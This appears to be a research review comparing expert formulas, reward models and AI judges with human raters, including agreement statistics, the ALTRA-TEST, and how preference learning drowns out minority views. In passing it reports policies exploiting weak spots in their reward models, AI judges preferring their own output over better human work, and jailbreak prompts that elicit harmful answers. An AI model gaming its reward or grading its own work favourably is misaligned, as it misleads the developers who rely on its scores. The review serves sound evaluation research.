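Armstrong found 11 published comparisons of experts with formulas fitted to the experts' own judgments. The formula was more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. The formulas were less accurate in a study of 116 interviewers who rated how likely Israeli conscripts were to succeed in the army. Judged by later disciplinary offences, the interviewers scored 0.230 and their formulas 0.216. The interviewers gave credit for independence, though there is no reason to expect independence to keep a soldier out of trouble, and the formulas applied that mistaken rule more consistently than the interviewers. Staying out of trouble is also arguably not quite what the interviewers were predicting.

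In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the mathematics with data from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". He therefore thought it safe to use bootstrapping "blindly" where nobody knows the outcomes. Both conclusions depend on C usually being small.

The largest collection of data suggests that formulas outperform the judges they model on average, but have little advantage over experts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version has 249 settings.) On average, the judges scored 0.55, their formulas scored 0.64, and C was only 0.05. For novices, C was 0.03 and the formula's advantage was 0.11. For experts, C was 0.17 and the advantage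 was only 0.01. The formula's advantage was also smaller when judges had to work out the cues for themselves (0.05) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.10).

These averages probably overstate the formulas' performance. Most of the settings were laboratory tasks, and in many of those the experimenter had generated the outcome from the cues, so a judge could have no other relevant knowledge. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the formulas' scores from the same cases used to fit them, and they note that only a test on new cases can establish how well the formulas perform.

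Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, because people making real decisions seldom get either. In the remaining 52 tasks, the formula's average gain over the judge was 0.07, and it outperformed the judge in 42 of them. The gain was again smaller for experts (0.03) than for novices (0.12). But when they corrected for measurement error, on a somewhat smaller set of tasks, the gain was slightly larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17). It is therefore unclear whether expertise makes a judge harder to outperform. Only one study gave novices and experts the same tasks, which were weather forecasts, and the formulas showed no gain there.

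Only four of the 52 tasks used another person's opinion as the standard, which most closely matches how developers test reward models. The average gain on those four tasks was 0.03, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Broken legs and overrides

The classic objection to formulas comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the debate over clinical and statistical prediction. Meehl pointed out that a person may notice a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not include, and he called such facts "broken-leg cues". Armstrong gives the example of a racehorse. A formula might predict that the horse has a good chance of winning based on its usual characteristics, but anyone who sees that it has a broken leg should ignore the formula.

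A good analyst would have included a variable for the horse's health, but this only solves the problem for facts like broken legs, which everyone knows about, and not for facts that nobody thought of in advance. Armstrong observes that no researcher had found the problem to be serious in practice, but studies of this size could hardly have detected it. If a decisive fact turns up in one case in 200, a formula that gets every such case wrong loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy. Among the 861 psychiatric patients, that would be about four people.

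A stronger reply is that people find too many exceptions like the broken leg. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl himself described studies in which clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and were free to overrule it. The clinicians generally did worse than the formula would have done alone, because they overruled it too often. Dawes had seen something similar at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, where staff stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors. He knew of no clinician who had been shown to do better than that formula.

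People who override a formula too often can still have useful information that the formula lacks. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a clinician overrules it in 20. If she chose those 20 at random, the formula would have been wrong in about four of them. Suppose it was wrong in eight. She has then corrected eight errors and spoiled 12 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. A study that recorded only the final accuracy would make her judgment look worthless, even though she found the formula's mistakes at twice the rate of chance.

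This suggests treating her doubts as a reason to look again rather than as a final judgment. The lens equation also supports this. In the worked example with C at 0.4, the formula scored 0.63 and the expert 0.66, but the best weighted combination of the two would score about 0.69.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein take a similar position in their book *Noise* (2021), where they argue for removing unwanted variation from professional judgment. In one example, underwriters at an insurance company independently priced the same five fictional customers. Their prices typically differed by 55%, about five times what most of the underwriters and executives had expected. Kahneman and his colleagues recommend rules, algorithms and averaging, but warn that rules can discard important information that individual judges hold. They advise keeping intuition but using it after reducing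 the noise.

They use "noise" to mean more than random error. It includes differences in overall severity, passing effects such as mood and fatigue, and lasting differences in how particular judges react to particular features of a case. They tentatively suggest that these lasting differences are usually the largest part. A rater who always marks down answers that recommend ibuprofen to people with kidney conditions would show this kind of pattern, but it would be noise only if the rater were wrong.

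### What carries over to reward models

Reward models have the same advantage of consistency, because they always give the same text the same score. They also share the corn experts' problem of giving one feature too much weight.

Unlike these formulas, reward models can represent exceptions. A weighted sum can't express the rule that ibuprofen is good advice unless the user has a kidney condition. When two replies are compared, a cue about the user would add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. A neural network can learn the rule, so a reward model could capture some of the valid judgment that C measures in the old studies. It would still need enough examples, which are hard to get for exceptions.

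The same flexibility weakens one of the main reasons the old formulas worked. Experts had chosen the cues and knew whether each should raise or lower the prediction, so even weights of random size did well. Nobody does this for a reward model, which learns its own features from the text and may rely on length. A network with millions of parameters can also fit quirks in the ratings that a formula with 11 weights could not.

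A reward model learns from many raters, so the fair comparison is often with a panel rather than a single person. Goldberg's formula did slightly worse than the panel average, but results from other studies are mixed. Armstrong reports that a formula for graduate admissions beat the committee's average rating, and that in another study most formulas fitted to single judges beat the combined forecast of all 98 judges. For insurance salesmen, a formula based on the managers' consensus did no better than the managers' combined forecasts. Panels are also expensive. Goldberg suggested modelling the panel's average when its members couldn't judge every case, and a reward model does something similar when each pair of replies gets only one rating.

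The most serious difference is that much of what raters judge, such as tact, has no checkable outcome, and G, Re and C can't be measured without one. Developers who train a reward model on such judgments are bootstrapping blindly, as Camerer recommended, but they don't know whether C is small for their raters. Using a panel majority as the outcome doesn't solve this, because a rater who correctly disagrees with the majority then lowers the measured C.

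## How often reward models and AI judges outperform individual raters

When there are no outcomes to check against, researchers mostly compare models with raters by how often each agrees with other people. Trained reward models and prompted AI judges need separate treatment because they can outperform a rater for different reasons. A reward model has learned from a particular pool of raters, so it can outperform any one of them by averaging out their mistakes. An AI judge may never have seen that pool's choices, and any advantage it has comes from its general training and the instructions in its prompt.

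### A reward model and the raters who trained it

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a reward model, its raters and the researchers agreed about summaries of Reddit posts. A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had found that their raters liked summaries the researchers thought poor. To avoid this problem, the OpenAI team trained its raters on comparisons it had already judged, explained its own choices, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the raters who performed worst.

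Most of the roughly 65,000 comparisons in the dataset got a single rating. But each rater also judged some comparisons from a shared pool, and the researchers judged some too, so the team could calculate agreement rates. These are the rates, with one standard error, for pairs of summaries written by a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward model had 6.7 billion parameters.

| | Another rater | Reward model | Panel of three or more raters |
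|---|---|---|---|
| Rater agreed with | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 74.4% ± 2.0 |
| Researcher agreed with | 77.7% ± 2.1 | 78.0% ± 3.9 | 84.4% ± 3.3 |

The reward model predicted a rater's choice 2.2 percentage points better than another rater did. If the two standard errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The model agreed with the researchers' choices only 0.3 points more often than a single rater did, with a standard error of more than four points. The model could therefore be slightly better than a rater, just as good, or slightly worse. The panel did better than the model in both comparisons, though its leads are also within two standard errors.

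A reward model's size affected how often it agreed with people. A model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with raters 65.8% of the time and with researchers 72.2% of the time, both lower than the rates for a single rater.

Stiennon and colleagues repeated the measurement on three other sets of summaries, without the researchers. The larger reward model predicted a rater's choice more often than another rater did on one set (62.3% against 60.4%) and less often on two (69.7% against 70.8%, and 66.5% against 66.9%). The last pair is for news articles, which were not used to train the reward model. On all three sets, a panel predicted the rater's choice better than the model did.

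The reward model did not consistently match a panel's verdict more often than a single rater did. On the first set, the model matched the panel 72.5% of the time, while a single rater matched the rest of the panel 74.4% of the time. On the other three sets, the model matched 75% to 80% of the time and single raters 66% to 75%, but the model's figures there have standard errors of six to ten percentage points because few comparisons had enough ratings to form a panel.

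### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement rates understate accuracy, since two people who are each usually right will still disagree whenever one of them slips. To estimate accuracy from the table, suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that every rater finds it with the same probability a, and that errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.686, which gives a = 0.805

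The reward model's accuracy, m, follows from how often it agrees with a rater:

a·m + (1 − a)(1 − m) = 0.708, which gives m = 0.84

A majority vote of three such raters would be right 90% of the time.

On these assumptions, a rater is wrong on 19.5% of comparisons. A vote of three raters halves that error rate, while the reward model reduces it by about a fifth, to 16%.

The model and a single rater disagree on 29 of every 100 comparisons. The model is right on about 16 of these and the rater on about 13, so the rater is right in 44% of their disagreements. A developer who always sides with the model gains a net three or four correct verdicts per 100 comparisons, but discards about 13 correct verdicts from the rater. This loss shrinks as the model improves, but even if the model were right 95% of the time, the rater would still be right in about 18% of disagreements.

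The standard errors matter even more after this conversion. If both measured rates were off by one standard error, so that raters really agreed with each other 70.3% of the time and with the model 69.0%, the rater's accuracy would be 82% and the model's 80%.

Separate data support part of the calculation. In the training set, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers equally often. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three raters should agree with researchers about 78% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues found 77%. Voting would not have raised agreement with researchers if raters had only been guessing on the hard comparisons, so at least some of their disagreement was random error that voting removed.

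The researchers' own choices don't fit, though. They agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, with a standard error of four points, which is no more often than they agreed with the raters they had trained. Their agreement with raters implies that a researcher was right about 95% of the time, and their agreement with the reward model implies 91%, so two researchers should have agreed on 84% to 91% of comparisons.

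The most likely explanation is that many comparisons had no single right answer. Stiennon and colleagues say much of the noise arose because the comparisons were difficult and subjective. In their example, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite expressed. The other is accurate but covers only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The calculation above would count three or four of these seven raters as mistaken, when they may only have weighed coverage and accuracy differently.

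Researchers who had discussed comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or it may have settled which qualities should count for more, which would raise agreement even if no one's original judgment was wrong.

The assumption of independent errors probably also overstates the reward model's accuracy, because the calculation counts any mistake the model learned from these raters as correct.

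### Crowdworkers left to their own judgment

Anthropic's early work gives a second comparison, with raters who had much less guidance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with an AI system and choose between two responses at each turn. Some chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for writing quality without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's.

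The researchers agreed with these crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, their largest preference model (their name for a reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. It agreed with the crowdworkers even more often, as one would expect from its training.

This fits the idea that a model can learn what the raters were aiming for without learning all their mistakes. But sampling error alone is nearly three points on 320 comparisons, so a slight lead is weak evidence. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

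The same model had a much larger lead on a different test, Anthropic's set of comparisons for measuring helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the response that the test's designers considered better 86% of the time, while another research group had reported a mean human score of 75%. The 11-point lead is hard to attribute to chance, but it is an average, and the model's most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty.

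### Reward models and AI judges on the same comparisons

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested trained reward models and AI judges on 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. On the harder prompts, the best trained reward model predicted 66.6% of votes, GPT-4o prompted as a judge predicted 67.7%, and a group of AI judges predicted 68.6%. A baseline that used only the length of the answers predicted 59.8%.

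So the AI judges did at least as well as the best reward model without any training on these votes. It is impossible to tell whether either kind outperformed a human rater, because each comparison had only one vote, which doesn't show how often a second visitor would have agreed with the first. A score of 67% would be close to the best possible if visitors typically split 70 to 30, but poor if they typically split 90 to 10, because a second visitor would then agree with the first 82% of the time.

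Frick and colleagues also collected answers to 2,555 questions and could check whether the answers were correct. The best reward model averaged 69% and the best AI judge, Claude 3.5, averaged 68%. Claude did better on mathematics (86% against 79%), but the reward model did better on programming, where it scored 68% and Claude scored 54%, barely above guessing. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss the large gap in programming.

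Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same small language model, then had people compare the results in about 12,000 votes. A reward model's accuracy in predicting individual votes was the best predictor of how good its language model would be. Its score in its weakest categories of prompt was a better predictor than its average score. The researchers think this is because a language model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

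### Comparing AI judges with experts

Developers increasingly give AI judges a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer should contain. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of health advice, has GPT-4.1 check replies against criteria that physicians wrote. To test the grader, the team compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same replies. GPT-4.1 scored above the average physician on five of the seven themes.

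A rubric supplies knowledge that the judge, or a lay rater, might lack. If a criterion requires the reply to warn someone with a kidney condition against ibuprofen, the judge only has to find the warning. Part of the credit for the judge's performance therefore belongs to the physicians who thought of the criterion, and any consideration they left out won't affect the score.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations. When experts compared finished pieces of work, an AI judge agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another slightly more often, 71% of the time.

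In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write better research plans, using an AI judge in place of a reward model. Another model extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each published paper. The model in training was given only the goal. The judge, a frozen copy of that model, was also given the requirements and had to list any faults in how the plan handled each one, such as vagueness or an overlooked flaw. The reward depended mainly on the share of requirements that the plan met without a fault.

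Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals. They approved 84% of the requirements, but the judge enforced the other 16% as well. The judge was evidently good enough to push the plans in a direction experts liked, even though it was no more capable than the model it was grading. This is only indirect evidence of its accuracy, because the experts' preference for the finished plans doesn't measure how often the judge's verdict on a particular plan matched an expert's, or whether training with one expert as the grader would have produced better plans.

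When the judge is a copy of the model that wrote the text, it may favor that text. Epoch AI, a research group, tried recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Taking a vote among several of the judge's verdicts would not remove this preference, because the verdicts would share it.

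### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

The agreement rate an AI judge needs before it can replace a rater depends on how well the raters agree among themselves. In 2025 Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a statistical test for this, the Alternative Annotator Test. Suppose four people have rated the same 100 replies. The test sets one person aside and compares how well that person's ratings and the AI judge's ratings each match those of the other three. It repeats this for each person, and the judge passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

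The judge can win even if it matches the other raters less well than the person does. Because AI ratings are much cheaper, the test adds 0.10 to the judge's score against crowdworkers, 0.15 against skilled raters and 0.20 against experts. A judge can therefore pass while agreeing with the experts less than a typical expert does.

The test also needs the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens in preference data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement by comparing panels instead of people. Their test, published in November 2026, works as follows:

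1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, as large as the original set.
2. For each item, pick three human ratings at random. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the AI judge's rating.
3. Calculate the agreement within the all-human panels and within the mixed panels, on a scale called Krippendorff's alpha where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.
4. Subtract the human figure from the mixed figure, then add a margin equal to a tenth of the human disagreement.
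5. Repeat this hundreds of times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the judge can pass if agreement in the mixed panels stays clearly above 0.56. The test is stricter when people agree more. Experts rating how well captions described photographs had an agreement of 0.87, which left a margin of only 0.013. The best judge lowered the panel's agreement to 0.85 and failed.

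Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. In 49 of those passes (about a quarter of all combinations), agreement rose when the judge replaced a person. In another 12, it fell by no more than the allowed margin. Using each judge's best prompt for each dataset raised the number of passes to 95, but taking the best of up to five attempts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

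Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the judge. All 11 judges of text passed when deciding how many stars a restaurant review deserved. None passed on any of four datasets, which covered how persuasive an argument was, how severe hate speech was, how lonely a writer seemed, and the photograph captions. Agreement among people was 0.31 on persuasiveness and 0.90 on loneliness, and the best judge lowered these to 0.18 and 0.61.

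One dataset had known answers, which allowed a check on accuracy. People sorting small photographs into ten categories were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Sorting photographs has clear right answers, though, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the raters.

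A pass also means little when the raters hardly agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. This seriously limits its use for reward modelling, because agreement on preferences is often lower. Agreement was between 0.01 and 0.12 among people comparing AI-generated images, web pages, speech or videos. It was higher for text responses, at 0.28, and replacing one person with a judge changed it to between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on the judge.

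All 18 models were prompted AI judges, but the test needs only a verdict on each item, so it would also work for a reward model. A rough version can be calculated from the summarisation figures. If each of the two options is right about half the time, alpha is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one, so the 68.6% agreement among Stiennon's raters corresponds to 0.37. Replacing one rater in three with the larger reward model would raise alpha to about 0.40, and the test would allow a fall of 0.06, so the reward model would pass even after allowing for the standard errors. On the other three sets of summaries, the estimates are too uncertain for a pass. The data can therefore justify using the reward model in place of a rater on one of the four sets, even though they can't show that it is better than a rater.

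### What a pass can conceal

Omar and colleagues simulated ten raters in two groups, each with its own right answer to every question. The split ranged from nine-to-one to five-to-five. A judge that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when it made somewhat more random errors than the human raters. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even when it made fewer random errors than the human raters.

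This happens because of how the test forms its panels. With nine raters in one group and one in the other, seven out of ten panels of three contain nobody from the smaller group, so a judge that agrees with that group lowers the agreement of nearly every panel it joins. Omar and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour for a test of whether a judge preserves what the raters have in common, but it means a judge can drop a minority judgment completely and still pass.

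They propose two variants for developers who want to keep such judgments. The first runs the test separately within each group of raters. They tried it on a dataset in which 123 people had rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with all the raters together, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed within every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

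These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. All of them were narrow, and with 13 tests per judge, some could occur by chance. The three failures among Latinx raters also rest on the same 22 people, so they aren't independent evidence. They are still a good reason to collect more ratings from that group before using any of the three judges.

Testing by group works only if the developer has recorded the characteristic that matters. If the dataset had been about medicines, splitting the raters by age or race would not have separated the pharmacists from everyone else. A developer also cannot find the groups by looking for items on which ratings vary, because Omar and colleagues point out that a minority perspective and noise look the same in those ratings.

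The second variant doesn't need groups. It fails judges that raise the panel's agreement by more than the margin, as well as those that lower it, on the grounds that ratings more uniform than people's own misrepresent them. In the simulations, this cut the pass rate of judges more accurate than the raters from 98% to 3%. The variant also needs more data. With a slightly wider margin, it passed only 36% of judges exactly as noisy as the raters when it used 200 items, and 52% when it used 300.

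A reward model that has perfectly learned its raters' preferences would fail this variant, though it would easily pass the ordinary test. Suppose every comparison splits the raters seven to three, and the majority prefers the first option as often as the second. The model always sides with the majority, so replacing one rater in three with it raises average agreement from 58% to 66%, or from 0.16 to 0.32 on the alpha scale. This is about twice the rise that the margin allows.

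## How a single score hides disagreement between groups of raters

A reward model that always follows the majority does no harm when the minority's votes are mistakes, but when those votes reflect a settled view, it rejects the same people's judgments every time. The usual tests may not reveal this, since the ALTRA-TEST simulations showed that a judge that follows the larger group can pass them.

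### Two pools of raters with the same gap

Suppose that for the back-pain prompt, 70% of ratings favour reply B, which suggests paracetamol, over reply C, which only refers the user to a pharmacist.

In one pool of raters, everyone who reads carefully prefers B, but 30% of ratings go to C by mistake. In another pool, nobody makes a mistake, but 70% of raters choose B because they want the chatbot to help at once, and 30% choose C because they think it should leave medicines to a pharmacist. Both pools produce the same Bradley-Terry gap between B and C, ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

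A policy that always gives the higher-scoring reply would suit everyone in the first pool. In the second pool, it would give the same 30% of people the reply they like less every time the issue came up.

Asking the raters to judge the same pair again would distinguish the two pools. In the first, a rater would repeat their earlier choice only 58% of the time, the same rate at which two different raters would agree. In the second, every rater would repeat their earlier choice. But a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the reply, not the rater's identity, and most pairs get only one rating.

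The losses also accumulate across features. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) points out that one user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. If users split 70 to 30 on each feature, and the splits are independent, only 34% of users get the version they prefer on all three.

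### How preference learning counts votes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's income, instructions or mood. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Here, a reply's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

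Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The few low-income customers need the information badly. The following table puts invented numbers on the example, with three possible replies:

| Reply | Value to well-off students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
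|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the grant | 4 | 30 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| Essay advice | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Interview advice | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

Only low-income students choose the grant reply, so it wins 20% of its comparisons. Essay advice beats the grant reply 80% of the time and interview advice every time, for an average of 90%. The reward model therefore ranks the grant reply last, although it has the highest average value. If the grant reply were worth 3,000 points to low-income students instead of 30, the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone.

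Borda count can disagree with majority rule, though. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But Y beats Z every time, so Y has a Borda count of 0.7 and X only 0.6. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would score Y about 0.3 points above X and predict that Y beats X 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer Y to X.

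Y is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it comes first only because Z was in the comparisons. The 60% majority could give X the highest Borda count by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the system may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

They also find that hidden context does not harm the ranking if it adds the same kind of random noise to every reply. The learned order then matches the order of the average values, which is why the first pool's mistakes are harmless. They don't claim that average value is always the better guide. They note that a method that gave full weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would cater to whoever held the most extreme views.

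### Predicting a spread of values

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible values instead of one score. In one version the model predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for each reply. The probability that a rater prefers A is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. A large σ means that the reply's value depends heavily on information the model isn't given. This spread should remain however much data the developers collect, unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of a set of fixed values on the scale.

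The researchers summarise a whole dataset with r², the share of the variation in value that the text of the replies accounts for. They attribute the rest to hidden context. They tested the measure on Anthropic's early preference data, which has separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. It dropped to 0.53 when they mixed the two datasets without marking which ratings were which.

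So the measure detected a mixture that the researchers had created. But the categorical version of the model gave an r² of 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, the same value the first version gave for the mixture. No fixed value of r² therefore indicates a problem, and the measure is useful mainly for comparing datasets with the same version of the model.

The next test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The distributional models did worse when they ranked replies by mean predicted value, at 31% and 32%. Ranking replies by the bottom 1% of their predicted values cut the rates to 20% and 13%, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about two points lower than the standard model's.

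This cautious ranking protects a minority from replies it would hate, but it doesn't help the low-income students, who badly want a reply that most raters find useless.

### What reward models do with contested pairs

In theory, a Bradley-Terry model should at least give a contested pair a small score gap. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens, using the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Four people had judged each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs of replies, and three to five had scored the replies in each of HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs. Raters favoured opposite replies on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

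Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs to infer why raters had disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. Errors in a reply were a factor in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. The researchers did not ask the raters for their reasons, and they agreed only moderately with each other on the causes.

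They then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs held out of training. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores from labels that combined the raters' views. Its scores for the two replies in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most raters saw a tie. Where raters strongly favoured opposite replies, the average difference was 1.34, closer to that for a clear win than for a tie.

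A small gap between scores also did not predict disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that models that produce a single score gave a strongly contested pair a smaller gap than an agreed one between 40% and 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority verdict made almost no difference. Perhaps contested pairs often differ in conspicuous ways, such as length, and the models score such pairs far apart.

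Distributional models detected disagreement better, at 55% to 65%, but even the best would rank a contested pair and an agreed one in the wrong order about a third of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version was also less accurate, predicting 53% of individual MultiPref votes compared with 66% for the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly each rater preferred a reply, was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model.

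An AI judge also picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed, in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones on MultiPref. When people disagreed over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. This judge would therefore penalize a chatbot for following a developer's policy of refusing whenever a substantial minority objects.

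### How much of the drop in accuracy is real

Four raters give only a rough idea of how a population would split. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests. They compared the raters' average preferences with the gaps between the scores that six reward models gave the two replies. The best model had a correlation of 0.40 with the raters across all pairs, but only 0.17 across the 325 pairs with the most disagreement. Another model's correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.02. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's better-known claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers, but their criticisms don't concern this result.

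*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop in a smaller experiment. Three annotators estimated how many of ten people would prefer each reply in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one right answer and 0.57 when it had several.

Some of the drop is unavoidable. Where preferences nearly cancel out, the average differences between replies are small, so even a good model will track them less closely. Jiang and colleagues' result is still a problem for policy training, because a score that favours one of two equally popular replies teaches the policy to stop producing the other.

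The same caution applies to HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on the majority votes was 80% accurate on posts with unanimous labels but 58% accurate on disputed ones. But suppose people in general split 60 to 40 between two labels on the disputed posts. When three raters divide two to one on such a post, their majority matches the general majority only 60% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the general majority's label would then score 60%, barely better than the one in the study.

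The classifier's confidence is more worrying. When it was wrong about posts that raters had split between "hateful" and "offensive", it gave its answer an average probability of 71%. Training on the proportions of votes lowered this to 65% without improving accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a separate output for each of 106 frequent raters and then averaged the outputs, which merged the raters' individual views again. This version gave its wrong answers an average probability of 50%, but its accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%.

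For about 43% of the disputed test posts, raters disagreed only over whether the post was "hateful" or "offensive", which suggests that they draw that line in different places. Raters also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs who chose different labels for these posts, 58% had highlighted mostly the same words, so many of them had evidently noticed the same thing and judged it differently. But with three raters per post and no second round of rating, Muhumuza and colleagues can't distinguish a lasting difference in standards from a momentary one. They also didn't test reward models, and they present the application to RLHF as a hypothesis.

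### When more than one reply is acceptable

Asking raters to pick a winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies separately as acceptable or not. Three people judged the same three replies to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the replies were acceptable to two or more of the three people, so keeping only the winner would discard at least one reply that most of them accepted.

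One of the paper's examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who must choose between these answers can't record that both make sense.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems, because each panel had only three people. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If each judgment had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted replies. The written explanations are better evidence that people had reasons for accepting the runners-up. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A model that gave both dates almost the same score would have preserved most of the information. The second date would be lost only if a developer or a policy kept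 just the top-scoring reply.

### Raters who have no settled view

Some minority votes don't express a view that a model ought to preserve. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Such answers can produce the 70/30 split in a third way. If 40% of raters firmly prefer B and the other 60% choose at random, B wins 70% of the votes and the gap is again 0.85. All the raters who have a view prefer B, and the 30% who chose C are not a group with a shared preference.

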